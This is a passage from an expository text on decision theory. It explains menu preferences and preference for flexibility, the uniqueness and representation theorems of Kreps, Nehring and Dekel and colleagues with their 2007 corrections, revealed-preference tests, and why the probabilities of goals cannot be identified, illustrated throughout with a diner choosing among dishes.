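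Another remedy keeps the same menus but requires more information than a ranking. Nehring (1999), in *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework*, considers bets whose prizes are menus. For instance, a diner might choose between a restaurant that serves two dishes and a coin toss between one that serves a single dish and one that serves three. A diner with the plain goals is indifferent, since the average of 4 and 6 is 5. A diner with the graded goals prefers the two-dish restaurant, because the average of 3 and 6 is 4.5. Although the two diners rank menus identically, they differ in how much more they value one menu than another.

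A *score* gives each menu a number so that the differences between the numbers are meaningful, as well as their order. If a person chooses between bets on menus by expected utility, their choices determine the score except for its unit and zero point, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Some scores equal the expected value of the best choice from each menu and others don't, and it is possible to test which do.

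### Recovering the weights from a score

The yes-or-no goals in Kreps's proof can also be described by the items the diner likes. A menu meets the goal "get something in E" if it contains at least one item from the set E. Each goal has a weight, w(E), and a menu's score is the sum of the weights of the goals it meets.

These simple goals are enough to build any other. Say that under some appetite steak is worth 1, fish 0.6 and chicken 0. A menu with fish but no steak provides 0.6, and steak provides another 0.4. So the best available utility is always

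0.6 × (1 if the menu has steak or fish, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (1 if the menu has steak, otherwise 0).

Any utility function over finitely many items can be split into layers, one for each step from a utility level to the next. The size of each step is the weight of a yes-or-no goal, "get something at least as good as the higher level". The lowest level adds the same amount to every menu. Since the steps are positive, the expected utility of a menu's best item is always a sum of yes-or-no goals with positive weights, plus a constant.

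We can also go in the other direction and find the weights from the score. Take the full menu and remove all the items in E. The goals that the diner can no longer meet are those whose acceptable items all lie inside E. So the loss in score is

L(E) = the sum of w(F) over the non-empty sets F inside E.

For a single item x this is simply w({x}), so the weight of "get x" is the amount by which the full menu loses value without x. Removing x and y together loses the goals "get x", "get y" and "get x or y". Therefore

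w({x, y}) = L({x, y}) − L({x}) − L({y}).

For a set of three items, we subtract the weights of all the smaller sets inside it from the loss, and we do the same for larger sets. This method, called *conjugate Möbius inversion*, gives exactly one weight for each set except the set of all items, whose weight we can't find without giving a score to having no menu. We can ignore that weight because every menu meets the corresponding goal, "get anything at all", so it adds the same amount to every menu's score and doesn't affect comparisons.

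We can check this on the diner with two appetites, since we know what the answer should be. The full menu scored 1, and the score was 0.96 without chicken, 0.64 without steak and still 1 without fish. The single-dish goals therefore have weights of 0.04 for chicken, 0.36 for steak and 0 for fish. With only chicken left, the score was 0.1, a loss of 0.9. Subtracting the 0.36 for steak leaves 0.54 for "get steak or fish". The same steps give 0.06 for "get chicken or fish" and 0 for "get steak or chicken".

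These four positive weights come from splitting the two original appetites into layers. The steak appetite had probability 0.9, so its layers of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.54 and 0.36. But we can't tell from the score that those two layers came from the same appetite. Another diner might have a 36 percent chance of wanting only steak, a 54 percent chance of being equally happy with steak or fish, a 4 percent chance of wanting only chicken and a 6 percent chance of being equally happy with chicken or fish. That diner would give every menu the same score as the original one, even though they never think of fish as second best.

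So a score determines the weights of the yes-or-no goals, but it doesn't determine the goals if they can have more than two levels. In the table of goals for the count ranking, the last three rows give the same score apart from the unit and the starting point. In each, going from one dish to two raises the score twice as much as going from two to three. When the goals in these rows are split into yes-or-no layers, all three rows put equal weight on the three single-dish goals and the three two-dish goals. Dekel and colleagues note that restricting the goals to two levels, as Nehring does, gives a unique answer but typically not the shortest list. Here, the restriction requires six yes-or-no goals instead of three graded ones.

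The same calculation appears in studies of biodiversity. Nehring and Puppe's *Diversity* uses whales, rhinoceroses and sharks as an example. The set {whale, rhinoceros} stands for the attribute of being a mammal, and its weight is the value of having a mammal in the collection. A whale and a rhinoceros together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, because the attribute they share counts only once. The calculation doesn't require anyone to want a mammal. An earlier version of Nehring's paper, *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, uses attributes in a similar way for people who value freedom of choice in itself.

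### When a score is an average over goals

The inversion gives exactly one set of weights for every score, but some of the weights may be negative. If any of them is, no yes-or-no goals with positive weights produce that score. Goals with many levels can't produce it either, because each can be split into layers that are yes-or-no goals with positive weights.

Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, state that non-negative weights require the score to be monotone and *totally submodular*. For two menus, total submodularity means diminishing returns. It also places conditions on three or more menus at a time, and diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that these hold.

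A score can have diminishing returns and rank menus in a way that fits many sets of goals, even though no set of goals gives the score itself. Suppose menus of one, two, three and four dishes score 2, 4, 6 and 7. The gains from adding a dish are 2, 2 and 1, so they never increase, and the score gives the count ranking, which fits many sets of goals. Removing one dish from the full menu loses 1, which is the weight of each single-dish goal. Removing two loses 3, so each two-dish goal has weight 3 − 2 = 1. Removing three loses 5, but the three single-dish goals and three two-dish goals inside that set already account for 6. Each three-dish goal would therefore need weight −1, and weights can't be negative.

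Nehring expresses the requirement as an axiom about bets, which he calls *indirect stochastic dominance*. If, for every set E, one bet is at least as likely as another to leave the person with something from E, then the person must find the first bet at least as good. Each set E represents a yes-or-no goal, which is met if the person ends up with something from E. Among people who choose between bets on menus by expected utility, those who obey this axiom are exactly those who score each menu by the expected value of their best choice from it.

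### Three scores for the count ranking

Suppose a menu has k dishes, from one to three, and we score it by k, by the base-2 logarithm of k, or by k squared. All three scores increase with k, so they all give the count ranking. The logarithm suits someone who measures choice in yes-or-no questions, since picking one of two dishes takes one question and picking one of four takes two. With k squared, each added dish raises the score by more than the previous one did.

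The weight of each single-dish goal is the amount the full menu's value falls when one dish is removed. This is 3 − 2 = 1 for k, 1.585 − 1 = 0.585 for the logarithm, and 9 − 4 = 5 for the square. The weight of each two-dish goal is the loss from removing two dishes minus twice the loss from removing one. This is 2 − 2 = 0 for k, 1.585 − 1.170 = 0.415 for the logarithm, and 8 − 10 = −2 for the square.

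| | k | log₂ k | k² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of one dish | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score of two dishes | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Score of three dishes | 3 | 1.585 | 9 |
| Weight of each goal "get this dish" | 1 | 0.585 | 5 |
| Weight of each goal "get one of these two dishes" | 0 | 0.415 | −2 |

If we ignore the trivial goal and interpret the other weights as probabilities, someone who scores menus by k will accept only one particular dish, and each dish is equally likely to be that one. Someone who uses the logarithm of k has a 58.5 percent chance of wanting one particular dish and a 41.5 percent chance of being content with either of two. Someone who uses the square of k isn't averaging over goals of any kind, because there is a negative weight. Changing the unit or adding a constant wouldn't help, since neither can change the sign of a weight on a non-trivial goal.

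A choice between two coin tosses shows what the negative weight does. In the balanced bet, the diner gets steak and fish on heads and chicken and fish on tails. In the lopsided bet, they get all three dishes on heads and only fish on tails. Both bets offer steak half the time, chicken half the time and fish always. They differ only on the goal "get steak or chicken", which the balanced bet always meets and the lopsided bet meets half the time, so the balanced bet is at least as good whatever the diner turns out to want.

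Scoring by k gives both bets a 2 because it puts no weight on the goal that separates them. The logarithm scores the balanced bet higher, by 1 to 0.79, while the square scores the lopsided bet higher, by 5 to 4. A person who chooses the lopsided bet violates Nehring's axiom, because they give up a better chance of getting steak or chicken without improving their chance of getting any particular dish.

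The square may still make sense if the diner will eat two courses and can order the same dish twice, because a menu of k dishes then allows k² different meals. The diner may want steak followed by chicken, which requires both dishes to be on the menu, so having one makes the other more valuable. This can't happen with goals for a single dish. But if we treat whole meals as the items, k² is the number of items, and each meal gets a positive weight. A negative weight can therefore mean that the items on the menu aren't the things the person will finally choose.

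The ranking puts almost no limit on how the weight divides between fussy and easy-going goals. If menus of one, two and three dishes score 0, 99 and 100, each two-dish goal has 98 times the weight of each single-dish goal. If they score 1, 2 and 3, the two-dish goals have no weight. Any division between these is possible, and we can push the two-dish share as close to 100 percent as we like by making the third dish add less and less to the score.

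This limits what anyone can infer from a ranking of positions by power. Suppose a person says only that a position is more powerful if an agent can bring about more outcomes from it. Measuring power by the number of outcomes suggests that they expect the agent to want one particular outcome, while measuring it by the logarithm of that number suggests that several outcomes might do equally well. Both scales give the same ranking, so these suggestions come from the choice of scale and not from anything the person said.

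The scale matters once the person uses it to choose between risky prospects, such as a safe position with two possible outcomes and an even chance of one or three. These choices can provide evidence about the weights of the goals, but they may also show that no such weights exist. For example, someone who consistently maximises the expected square of the number of outcomes ranks sure positions exactly as Kreps's theorem requires, but no distribution over goals for single outcomes explains their choices between gambles.

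## How lotteries pin down the set of goals

Four different sets of goals fitted the choices of the diner who counts dishes, and no choice between ordinary menus could tell them apart. Dekel and colleagues tell them apart by putting lotteries on the menu. A *lottery* gives each dish with a known probability. For example, a restaurant might offer both steak and a surprise plate that is equally likely to be chicken or fish. The diner picks an item from the menu before the kitchen draws the dish.

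Dekel and colleagues also restrict the goals. Each one must be an *expected-utility function*, which assigns a lottery the average utility of its possible dishes, weighted by their probabilities. If steak is worth 2 and chicken 0, an even chance of either is worth 1. Without this restriction, a goal could assign a lottery any value, regardless of the utilities of its dishes, and many sets of goals would fit again.

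Lotteries also suit rankings of positions, because an agent can seldom guarantee an outcome. Tarsney already describes a position by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about from it.

### Questions that separate the four sets of goals

Suppose a menu has two items: steak, and an even chance of chicken or fish. Under the plain goals (the favourite worth 2, the other dishes 1), the best item is worth 2 to a diner who wants steak, 1.5 to one who wants chicken, and 1.5 to one who wants fish, so the menu is worth 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 5. Adding an even chance of steak or chicken leaves the total at 5. A diner who wants chicken values the new item at 1.5, which they could already get, and diners with the other two goals already have something better on the menu.

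With the graded goals, adding the same lottery raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5. One of those goals values chicken at 2, steak at 1 and fish at 0, so under that goal both original items are worth 1 and the new lottery is worth 1.5. The other two goals still contribute 2 and 1.5. The two diners therefore disagree about whether adding the lottery helps, even though they agree about every menu of sure dishes.

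This example comes from Dekel and colleagues. Two more additions are enough to separate all four sets of goals. In the table, "chicken or fish" means an even chance of each.

| Menu | Added lottery | Plain goals | Graded goals | All six strict orders | A coin toss for each dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {steak, chicken or fish} | steak or chicken | no gain | gain | gain | no gain |
| {steak, chicken or fish} | steak or fish | no gain | no gain | gain | no gain |
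| {steak or fish, chicken or fish} | steak or chicken | no gain | gain | gain | gain |

In the last row, the coin-toss diner gains because they might turn out to like everything except fish. Both original items give a 50 percent chance of fish, and the new one gives no chance of it.

Once menus can include lotteries, counting dishes is not enough to rank them all. The person also has to answer questions like these, and their answers settle which goals fit. Counting lotteries instead of dishes doesn't work, because a 50 percent chance of steak and a 50.1 percent chance would count as two items, and adding a near-copy of something on the menu would help as much as adding a new dish.

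### The axioms

The menu conv(A) contains every lottery that a person can produce by randomizing among the items of A. The *mixture* λA + (1 − λ)C of two menus contains one lottery for each pair of an item a from A and an item c from C, which gives a with probability λ and c otherwise. For example, an even mixture of {steak, chicken} and {fish} contains two lotteries, a 50–50 chance of steak or fish and a 50–50 chance of chicken or fish.

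| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The ranking is complete and transitive. | A ≽ B or B ≽ A; if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Continuity | A strict preference survives small enough changes to the menus. | For every A, the sets {B : B ≻ A} and {B : A ≻ B} are open |
| Nontriviality | Not all menus tie. | A ≻ B for some A and B |
| Indifference to randomization | Being able to toss a coin between items on the menu neither helps nor hurts. | A ~ conv(A) |
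| Monotonicity | A menu is at least as good as any of its subsets. | If B ⊆ A, then A ≽ B |
| Weak independence | If extra items help, they still help after mixing with a third menu. If they gain nothing, they still gain nothing. | For B ⊆ A: if A ≻ B, then λA + (1 − λ)C ≻ λB + (1 − λ)C; if A ~ B, the mixtures tie |
| Independence | Mixing two menus with a third in the same proportion does not change which is better. | If A ≻ B, then λA + (1 − λ)C ≻ λB + (1 − λ)C |

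The last two axioms apply to every menu C and every λ greater than 0 and at most 1. Continuity uses the *Hausdorff distance*, under which two menus are close if every item on each is close to some item on the other.

Kreps's second axiom is missing from the list because it follows from monotonicity and weak independence. Suppose that adding B to A gains nothing, and compare three mixtures:

L = ½A + ½(A ∪ B ∪ C)

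M = ½A + ½(A ∪ C)

R = ½(A ∪ B) + ½(A ∪ C)

R ties with M because A ∪ B ties with A. R contains every item in L, and L contains every item in M, so by monotonicity R is at least as good as L, and L is at least as good as M. All three therefore tie. If adding B improved A ∪ C, weak independence would make L strictly better than M, which contradicts the tie. So adding B does not improve A ∪ C, as Kreps's axiom requires.

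Weak independence also implies indifference to randomization if the ranking is a continuous weak order. Take a menu A with k items. Any lottery in conv(A) puts a weight of at least 1/k on one of them, so mixing A with conv(A), with a weight of 1/k on A, gives all of conv(A). Mixing conv(A) with itself also gives conv(A). If A and conv(A) did not tie, weak independence would imply that one of these mixtures ranks strictly above the other, although they are the same menu. Continuity extends the argument to infinite menus.

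### Three representations

Every representation in the 2001 paper applies an aggregator to the best achievable expected utilities, but they differ in which aggregators they allow. Each requires weak order, continuity and nontriviality, plus the axioms listed for it in the last column.

| Representation | Aggregator | Further axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Any rule that gives a continuous value and makes every goal relevant | Indifference to randomization |
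| Ordinal | Strictly increasing in every goal | Weak independence, monotonicity |
| Additive | A weighted sum or integral, with weights of either sign | Independence, L continuity (explained below) |
| Additive with positive weights | The expected best choice | Independence, monotonicity |

A goal is *relevant* if it makes the difference in at least one comparison between menus. With finitely many goals, this means that there are two menus that do not tie, even though they give the same best result under every other goal. Every goal in a representation must be relevant, because otherwise we could add goals that affect no comparison, and the set of goals would not be unique. Two utility functions that rank all lotteries in the same order count as one goal.

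By Theorem 1, a ranking has a weak representation exactly when it satisfies the axioms in the table. If one weak representation has finitely many goals, every other weak representation of that ranking has the same goals. With infinitely many, two representations can differ only in goals that are limits of the ones they share. The aggregator is also unique, apart from trivial changes such as relabeling the goals, or doubling one goal's utilities and having the aggregator halve them.

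With lotteries, the number of goals reflects how unsure a person is, which it did not in Kreps's setting. Dekel and colleagues call one person more uncertain than another if adding options to a menu matters to the first person whenever it matters to the second. Their Theorem 2 proves that the more uncertain person's set of goals contains the other's.

Theorem 3 proves existence for the ordinal representation and shows that expected-utility goals represent the ranking with the fewest goals. If an ordinal representation has finitely many expected-utility goals, any other set of goals that reproduces the ranking with a strictly increasing aggregator must have more, even if those goals violate expected utility. If the ranking needs infinitely many expected-utility goals, every alternative set is also infinite.

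Theorem 4 makes addition a real restriction. If a ranking has an additive representation, then every weak representation of it adds up the goals, once we rescale the menu values without changing their order. In Kreps's setting, any other way of combining goals could always be redescribed as adding up different ones. For example, the diner who multiplied the best results under two plain goals and added the third could be redescribed as adding up three different goals. Lotteries rule out this redescription. Steak and chicken are each worth 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 to that diner, but an even chance of the two is worth 1.5 × 1.5 + 1 = 3.25, although independence requires all three to tie. Under the substitute goals, all three are worth 7, so those goals no longer reproduce the diner's ranking.

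### Why two sets of goals cannot both fit

We can draw every lottery over three dishes as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents getting one dish for certain. Under an expected-utility goal, equally good lotteries lie on parallel straight lines. We can therefore use a menu with a straight edge to test for one particular goal.

Suppose a menu contains every lottery that gives each dish at most a 50 percent chance and fish at least a 10 percent chance. Removing the lower limit on fish enlarges the menu, but the best available chance of getting steak, chicken or fish is still 50 percent each. A diner with the plain goals is therefore indifferent between the two menus. The change matters only to a diner who might want anything except fish, because the best chance of avoiding fish rises from 90 to 100 percent.

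Dekel and colleagues prove uniqueness in the same way. Suppose two finite sets of goals fit one ranking, and the second contains a goal that the first lacks. They construct a menu with one straight edge for each goal in either set, then enlarge it by removing the edge for the extra goal. The larger menu has no better option for any goal in the first set, so the two menus tie. It does have a better option for the extra goal, so the second aggregator must give that improvement no weight. Dekel and colleagues then show that essentially every comparison that depends on this goal alone has the same form. The second aggregator must therefore give the goal no weight in any of them, so the goal was never relevant.

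Straight edges also explain the minimality result. The menu of all lotteries no better than a given lottery under one expected-utility goal has a single straight edge, and adding any other lottery improves it. If another set of goals fits the ranking, that menu must be the overlap of similar menus, one for each of several goals in the other set. Indifference to randomization makes those menus convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their items. If a finite number of convex shapes overlap in a region with a single straight edge, one of them must be that region. So some goal in the other set has the same edge. One goal cannot have the edges of two different expected-utility goals at the same lottery, because its regions nest inside one another. The other set therefore has at least as many goals as the expected-utility set.

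### From menus to functions

The existence proof works in the opposite direction, building the goals from the ranking. It first reduces the problem to closed, convex menus. Indifference to randomization lets us replace any menu with its convex hull, and continuity lets us add the lotteries on the hull's boundary, because they are at distance zero from the hull.

Next, we list every possible expected-utility goal. With K dishes, a goal is a list of K utilities s₁, …, s_K. Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't change the goal, so we can require the utilities to add up to 0 and their squares to add up to 1. With three dishes, the possible goals then form a circle. On a clock face, we can put the plain goals "steak", "chicken" and "fish" at twelve, four and eight, with the other two dishes tied in each case. "Anything but fish" is at two, opposite fish. The graded goals are at three, seven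 and eleven. The six strict orders are at the odd hours, and the coin-toss goals are at the even ones.

The *support function* of a menu A records the best expected utility that A offers under each possible goal:

σ_A(s) = the largest value of β₁s₁ + … + β_K s_K among the lotteries β in A,

where β₁ is the probability of the first dish, and so on. Four facts make it useful.

- A closed convex menu and its support function determine each other. To recover the menu, take all the lotteries that exceed σ_A under no goal.
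- A larger menu has a larger support function.
- The support function of a mixture is the average of the two support functions, because the best item in a mixture combines the best item from each menu.
- The distance between two menus is the largest gap between their support functions.

A ranking of menus is therefore also a ranking of functions on the set of all possible goals, which almost gives us a weak representation. For each goal, the support function gives the best utility achievable from the menu, and some continuous aggregator turns these utilities into a value that reproduces the ranking. But this construction uses every possible goal, and most of them are irrelevant.

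### Removing irrelevant goals

Dekel and colleagues keep a goal s only if, for every neighbourhood of s, there are two menus that are not tied in the ranking and whose support functions differ only inside that neighbourhood. The goals that meet this condition form a closed set, S*. Any closed set of goals that is enough to determine the ranking must contain S*.

The hard part is to show that S* suffices by itself. If it didn't, there would be a menu A inside a larger menu B such that the two do not tie, although their support functions agree on all of S*. We first assume B is better. By Zorn's lemma, there is a maximal menu M among those between A and B that are no better than A. M is not B, so part of its boundary lies inside B. We add a lottery just outside that part, at a point where M has a single tangent. This raises the support function only near one goal, which is not in S*, so a small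 enough addition cannot improve the menu. The result is a larger menu that is still no better than A, but M was maximal, so this is a contradiction. The argument is the same if B is worse.

That completes the weak representation. For the ordinal representation, relevance means that each goal makes a difference somewhere, and monotonicity means that this difference is an improvement. Weak independence extends the improvement to every other combination of best results, so the aggregator is strictly increasing everywhere.

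### From independence to an integral over goals

Independence gives more. By a theorem of Herstein and Milnor, a continuous ranking that satisfies it has a value that respects mixtures:

V(λA + (1 − λ)B) = λV(A) + (1 − λ)V(B).

Define a function W on support functions by letting W(σ_A) = V(A). Since mixing menus averages their support functions, W preserves averages, as V does. Let the menu containing only the equal-chance lottery over all dishes have value 0. Its support function is 0 everywhere, because every goal's utilities add up to 0. W is therefore linear, which means that if a support function is the sum of two others, its value is the sum of their values.

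If only finitely many goals were possible, a support function would be a list of numbers, and the only linear ways to value a list are weighted sums of its entries. The Riesz representation theorem is the same fact for continuous functions on a space like the circle of goals. To apply it, Dekel and colleagues first extend W to scaled differences of support functions, which come arbitrarily close to every continuous function. They also need a bound. W(f) must never exceed some fixed multiple of the largest absolute value of f. Given the bound, the theorem supplies a measure μ, which spreads weight over the goals, such that

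V(A) = ∫ σ_A(s) μ(ds).

This integral adds up the best achievable utility for each goal, weighted by μ. If μ gives weight to only finitely many goals, the integral is the sum from earlier sections.

When the ranking is monotonic, the bound needs no separate assumption, because a larger function never has a lower value. If the largest absolute value of f is m, then f never exceeds the constant function m, so W(f) is at most m times the value of the constant function 1. Monotonicity also makes the weights positive. They are not yet probabilities, because they mix how likely a goal is with how much it matters.

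For the diner with plain goals, μ puts equal weights at twelve, four and eight o'clock and no weight elsewhere. If someone ranks positions by power and their ranking satisfies these axioms, they also have a μ, and it is fixed except for the unit in which we measure it.

### The case for independence and what it assumes

Dekel and colleagues defend independence in two steps, the first of which is the usual argument for it. Suppose a diner prefers menu A to menu B and is offered two gambles, each decided by a coin tossed today. One gives them either A or a third menu, C, and the other gives them either B or C. The gambles differ only if the toss doesn't select C, so the diner should prefer the one with A.

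In a mixture of menus, however, the coin toss comes after the diner has ordered. The second step is to argue that the delay makes no difference. Let A be {steak, chicken} and C be {fish}. With an early toss, the diner gets fish half the time and otherwise orders steak or chicken, whichever they want then. With a late toss, they choose between a coin toss between steak and fish and a coin toss between chicken and fish. If their later preferences satisfy expected utility, they will choose the toss with steak in exactly the circumstances in which they would have ordered steak, so both arrangements give them the same chances of the same dishes. The diner only has to be sure that their later preferences will satisfy expected utility, even if they can't describe those circumstances.

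The argument therefore assumes that the person does not care when a coin is tossed, and that any uncertainty that matters to them will be resolved before they choose. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, reject both assumptions for people who know that their picture of the future is incomplete. Such a person may act as if a hostile nature will fill in the missing details after they have chosen. They then care about the timing of the coin toss, because it is a hedge only if it comes after nature has moved.

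Suppose a diner will want either steak or chicken, and the dish they want is worth 1 and the other 0. They think the probability of wanting steak could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and they judge each menu by the least favourable probability. Steak alone is then worth 0.3, and so is chicken alone. An even chance of the two is a hedge, worth 0.5 whatever the probability, so the diner strictly prefers it to either dish, which violates independence.

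Epstein and colleagues propose two models, and this diner values menus as the first describes. The diner still accepts indifference to randomization, because they expect to know what they want by the time they order. In the second model, the diner remains somewhat uncertain even then and would like to be able to toss a coin at the table, so indifference to randomization fails as well.

*Rationalizability of menu preferences* raises a different objection, to the lotteries themselves. The paper accepts that lotteries help identify the parts of a model, but treats them as a technical device when risk is not essential to what the model describes. Using lotteries also requires the decision-maker to rank menus of lotteries, not just menus of outcomes. The objection has some force in the case of the person who only counts. The lottery questions do separate the four sets of goals, but the person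 may have had no answers to them until someone asked. The objection has less force for positions from which every action has uncertain results, since ranking those positions requires comparing lotteries anyway.

### What the 2007 corrigendum corrected

Two of the theorems in the 2001 paper were false as printed. In 2007, Dekel and colleagues, joined by Todd Sarver, published counterexamples and stronger axioms. The axioms and theorems above are the corrected versions.

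The first error was in weak independence, which originally covered only additions that strictly improve a menu. The paper treated the clause about ties as a consequence, but Jacob Sagi found a ranking that shows it is not. In terms of dishes, a diner has two goals. Steak, chicken and fish are worth 0, 0 and 2 under the first and 0, 1 and 2 under the second, and a menu's value is the best result under one goal times the best result under the other. {steak} and {steak, chicken} tie because both are worth 0. When each is mixed evenly with {fish}, the first is worth 1 × 1 = 1 and the second is worth 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, so they no longer tie. This ranking satisfies the axioms that the 2001 paper gave for an ordinal representation, but it has none, because adding chicken to {steak} raises the best result under the second goal without raising the menu's value.

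Sagi's diner also violates Kreps's second axiom. A lottery that gives fish a quarter of the time and steak otherwise is worth 0.5 under both goals. Adding chicken to {steak} adds no value, but adding it to a menu of steak and this lottery raises the menu's value from 0.25 to 0.5. So the missing clause is what prevents an option that adds nothing to a menu from adding value once the menu has other options.

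The second error was in the additive theorem. The proof had assumed the bound that the Riesz theorem needs, as Christopher Chambers first pointed out. The corrigendum gives a ranking for which no bound exists. The ranking is built from an infinite sequence of goals that approach a limiting goal, the nth at distance 1/n² from it. A menu's score is the sum, over the goals in the sequence, of the best result under that goal minus the best result under the limiting goal. The sum is finite because nearby goals give nearly equal best results. But each goal in the sequence has a weight of 1, so the limiting goal would need a weight of minus infinity. The ranking therefore has no additive representation, even though it satisfies all the 2001 axioms.

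*L continuity* (for Lipschitz) excludes such cases. It requires a good menu G, a bad menu H and a number N such that, whenever A and B are at most ε apart and ε is less than 1/N,

(1 − Nε)A + NεG ≽ (1 − Nε)B + NεH.

Even if B is better than A, mixing a little of G into A and the same amount of H into B cancels B's advantage, and the amount needed is at most proportional to the distance between A and B. For a value that respects mixtures, this is equivalent to a limit on how fast the value can change as the menu changes.

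A smaller correction concerned the list of possible goals. The 2001 paper had scaled the utilities so that their absolute values added up to 1, but the distance between two menus equals the largest gap between their support functions only if the squares of the utilities add up to 1.

None of this affects the additive theorem for people who never mind extra options. The corrigendum proves that a ranking has an additive representation with positive weights if and only if it satisfies weak order, continuity, nontriviality, independence and monotonicity. L continuity is also unnecessary when the set of goals is finite. It matters when there may be infinitely many goals and some weights may be negative, which is why Cheung and Wang (2026) adopt it in *Scrutiny and Conservatism*. They model a doctor who may prefer to leave a promising experimental treatment off the menu for fear of being judged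 in hindsight against every available treatment.

*How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) still summarises the 2001 theorems using their original seven axioms.

### Testing the axioms on a finite number of choices

The theorems assume a complete ranking of infinitely many menus, which nobody will ever observe. Payró (2019), in *Revealed Preference and the Subjective State Space Hypothesis*, asks what a finite record of choices can establish. Suppose we watch someone make T choices, each between two menus, choosing C₁, …, C_T and rejecting D₁, …, D_T. We replace each menu by its closed convex hull. We also require that the person strictly prefer each menu they choose, since otherwise complete indifference would explain any record.

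If we mix all the chosen menus in some proportions and the rejected menus in the same proportions, independence implies that the chosen mixture is strictly better. An additive representation is therefore impossible if some proportions make the two mixtures the same menu. If the weights must be positive, a representation is also impossible when the chosen mixture lies inside the rejected one, because monotonicity would make it no better. Payró proves that if no proportions produce such a contradiction, some set of goals explains every choice.

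Suppose a diner chooses {steak} over {chicken}, but chooses an even chance of chicken or fish over an even chance of steak or fish. Mixing the two chosen options, with probability one third on the first and two thirds on the second, gives each dish with probability one third. Mixing the two rejected options in the same way gives the same result. An additive representation would have to value the first mixture above the second, even though they are identical, so none fits these choices, whatever the signs of its weights.

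If the rejected menu in the second choice also contains plain fish, the rejected mixture still includes the lottery with equal chances, but it is no longer the same menu as the chosen mixture. Positive weights still can't explain both choices, but a sum with a negative weight could. The negative weight might mean that the diner finds plain fish tempting.

A stricter condition tests whether the person knows what they will want. Their choices meet it if we can name one item from each chosen menu so that no mixture of the named items lies in the corresponding mixture of rejected menus. Choosing {steak} over {chicken} and {steak, chicken} over {steak} was the first pattern that required more than one goal. A diner who makes these choices passes the test for positive weights but fails this one.

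There are infinitely many possible sets of proportions, so a computer can't check them all one by one. When each menu consists of finitely many lotteries and their mixtures, Payró reduces the test to a system of nonlinear equations that has a solution exactly when the choices fail the test. A computer can look for a solution by minimising the total squared error. It has to find the true minimum, because a program that stops too early at an error above zero would pass choices that should fail.

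The record also limits how many goals are needed to explain a person's choices. If any additive representation explains T choices between pairs of menus, one with at most T goals does too. Sometimes all T are necessary. Suppose that a person chooses a menu of T dishes over each menu with one of those dishes missing. As with the count ranking, each dish must then be the sole favourite under some goal, so there must be at least T goals. The theorems distinguish people with infinitely many goals from those with finitely many, but no finite record can show that a person has infinitely many.

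We can learn even less from records without lotteries. Payró shows that choices between menus of sure dishes fit an additive representation with positive weights exactly when they fit Kreps's sum. If the weights can have either sign, Gorno's result carries over, and the choices fit whenever they are consistent with some complete ranking.

The uniqueness in Theorem 1 therefore requires the complete ranking, and a finite record of choices is not enough. Every choice in the record is strict, so we can change each goal slightly and still explain them all. Someone who has compared a hundred pairs of positions by power may have ruled out the plain goals, the graded ones, or positive weights altogether, but if any set of goals explains the comparisons, so do infinitely many others close to it.

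## Why the probabilities of the goals stay undetermined

A person's ranking of every possible menu of lotteries fits only one set of goals, but we can't work out from it how likely they think each goal is. A goal's probability affects the value of a menu only by multiplying the utilities under that goal. If we halve a goal's probability and double its utilities, the product stays the same, and so does the value of every menu.

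The *stake* of a goal is how much more a diner values getting the dish they want than getting the other one. The diner with a 0.9 chance of wanting steak and a 0.1 chance of wanting chicken has a stake of 1 for each goal. A second diner is equally likely to want either dish but has a stake of 1.8 when they want steak and 0.2 when they want chicken. For both diners, fish is worth 60 percent of the stake, whichever dish they want.

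| Menu | Chances 0.9 and 0.1, stakes 1 and 1 | Chances 0.5 and 0.5, stakes 1.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| {steak} | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 |
| {chicken} | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| {fish} | 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6 | 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6 |
| {steak, fish} | 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96 | 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.96 |
| {steak, chicken} | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 |

Lotteries can't be used to tell the two diners apart, because a lottery's utility is an average of its dishes' utilities, so multiplying those utilities by a number multiplies the lottery's utility by the same number. The diners even have the same set of goals, since multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of lotteries.

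The chances need not be even. Suppose a diner wants steak with probability p, and the stakes are 0.9/p when he wants steak and 0.1/(1 − p) when he doesn't. Each menu then has the same value for every p between 0 and 1. If p is one in a thousand, the stake for steak is 900. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, prove a general version for any finite set of goals. The goals can have any positive probabilities if we adjust the stakes to compensate, so the ranking rules out only a probability of zero.

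Kreps describes the person only as "uncertain about future tastes", and his sum contains no probabilities. Dekel and colleagues use a formula that allows for probabilities, but they write that "one can always rescale the utility functions to change the probabilities".

Savage avoided this problem by assuming that a prize is equally good whatever happens. Under that assumption, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry must think rain more likely. An umbrella would be a poor prize for this test, because people may prefer to win it on a wet day even if they think rain unlikely. In menu choice, the value of every dish depends on the goal, just as the umbrella's value depends on the weather. To find the probabilities, we need other evidence that separates how likely each goal is from how much is at stake under it.

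### Money and tomorrow's menu as yardsticks

Dekel and colleagues suggest adding a good whose value doesn't depend on the goal. Suppose each item is a dish together with some money, and the diner knows how much they will value money even though they don't know what they will want to eat. The value of a menu is then

V(M) = the sum over goals s of p(s) × (the highest u_s(dish) + m(money) on the menu),

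where p(s) is the probability of goal s and m, the utility of money, is the same for every goal.

Suppose $1 is worth 0.1 to both diners, whatever they want to eat. One restaurant gives a $1 voucher with the steak only, and another gives a voucher with the chicken only. How large must the chicken voucher be to make the two restaurants equally good?

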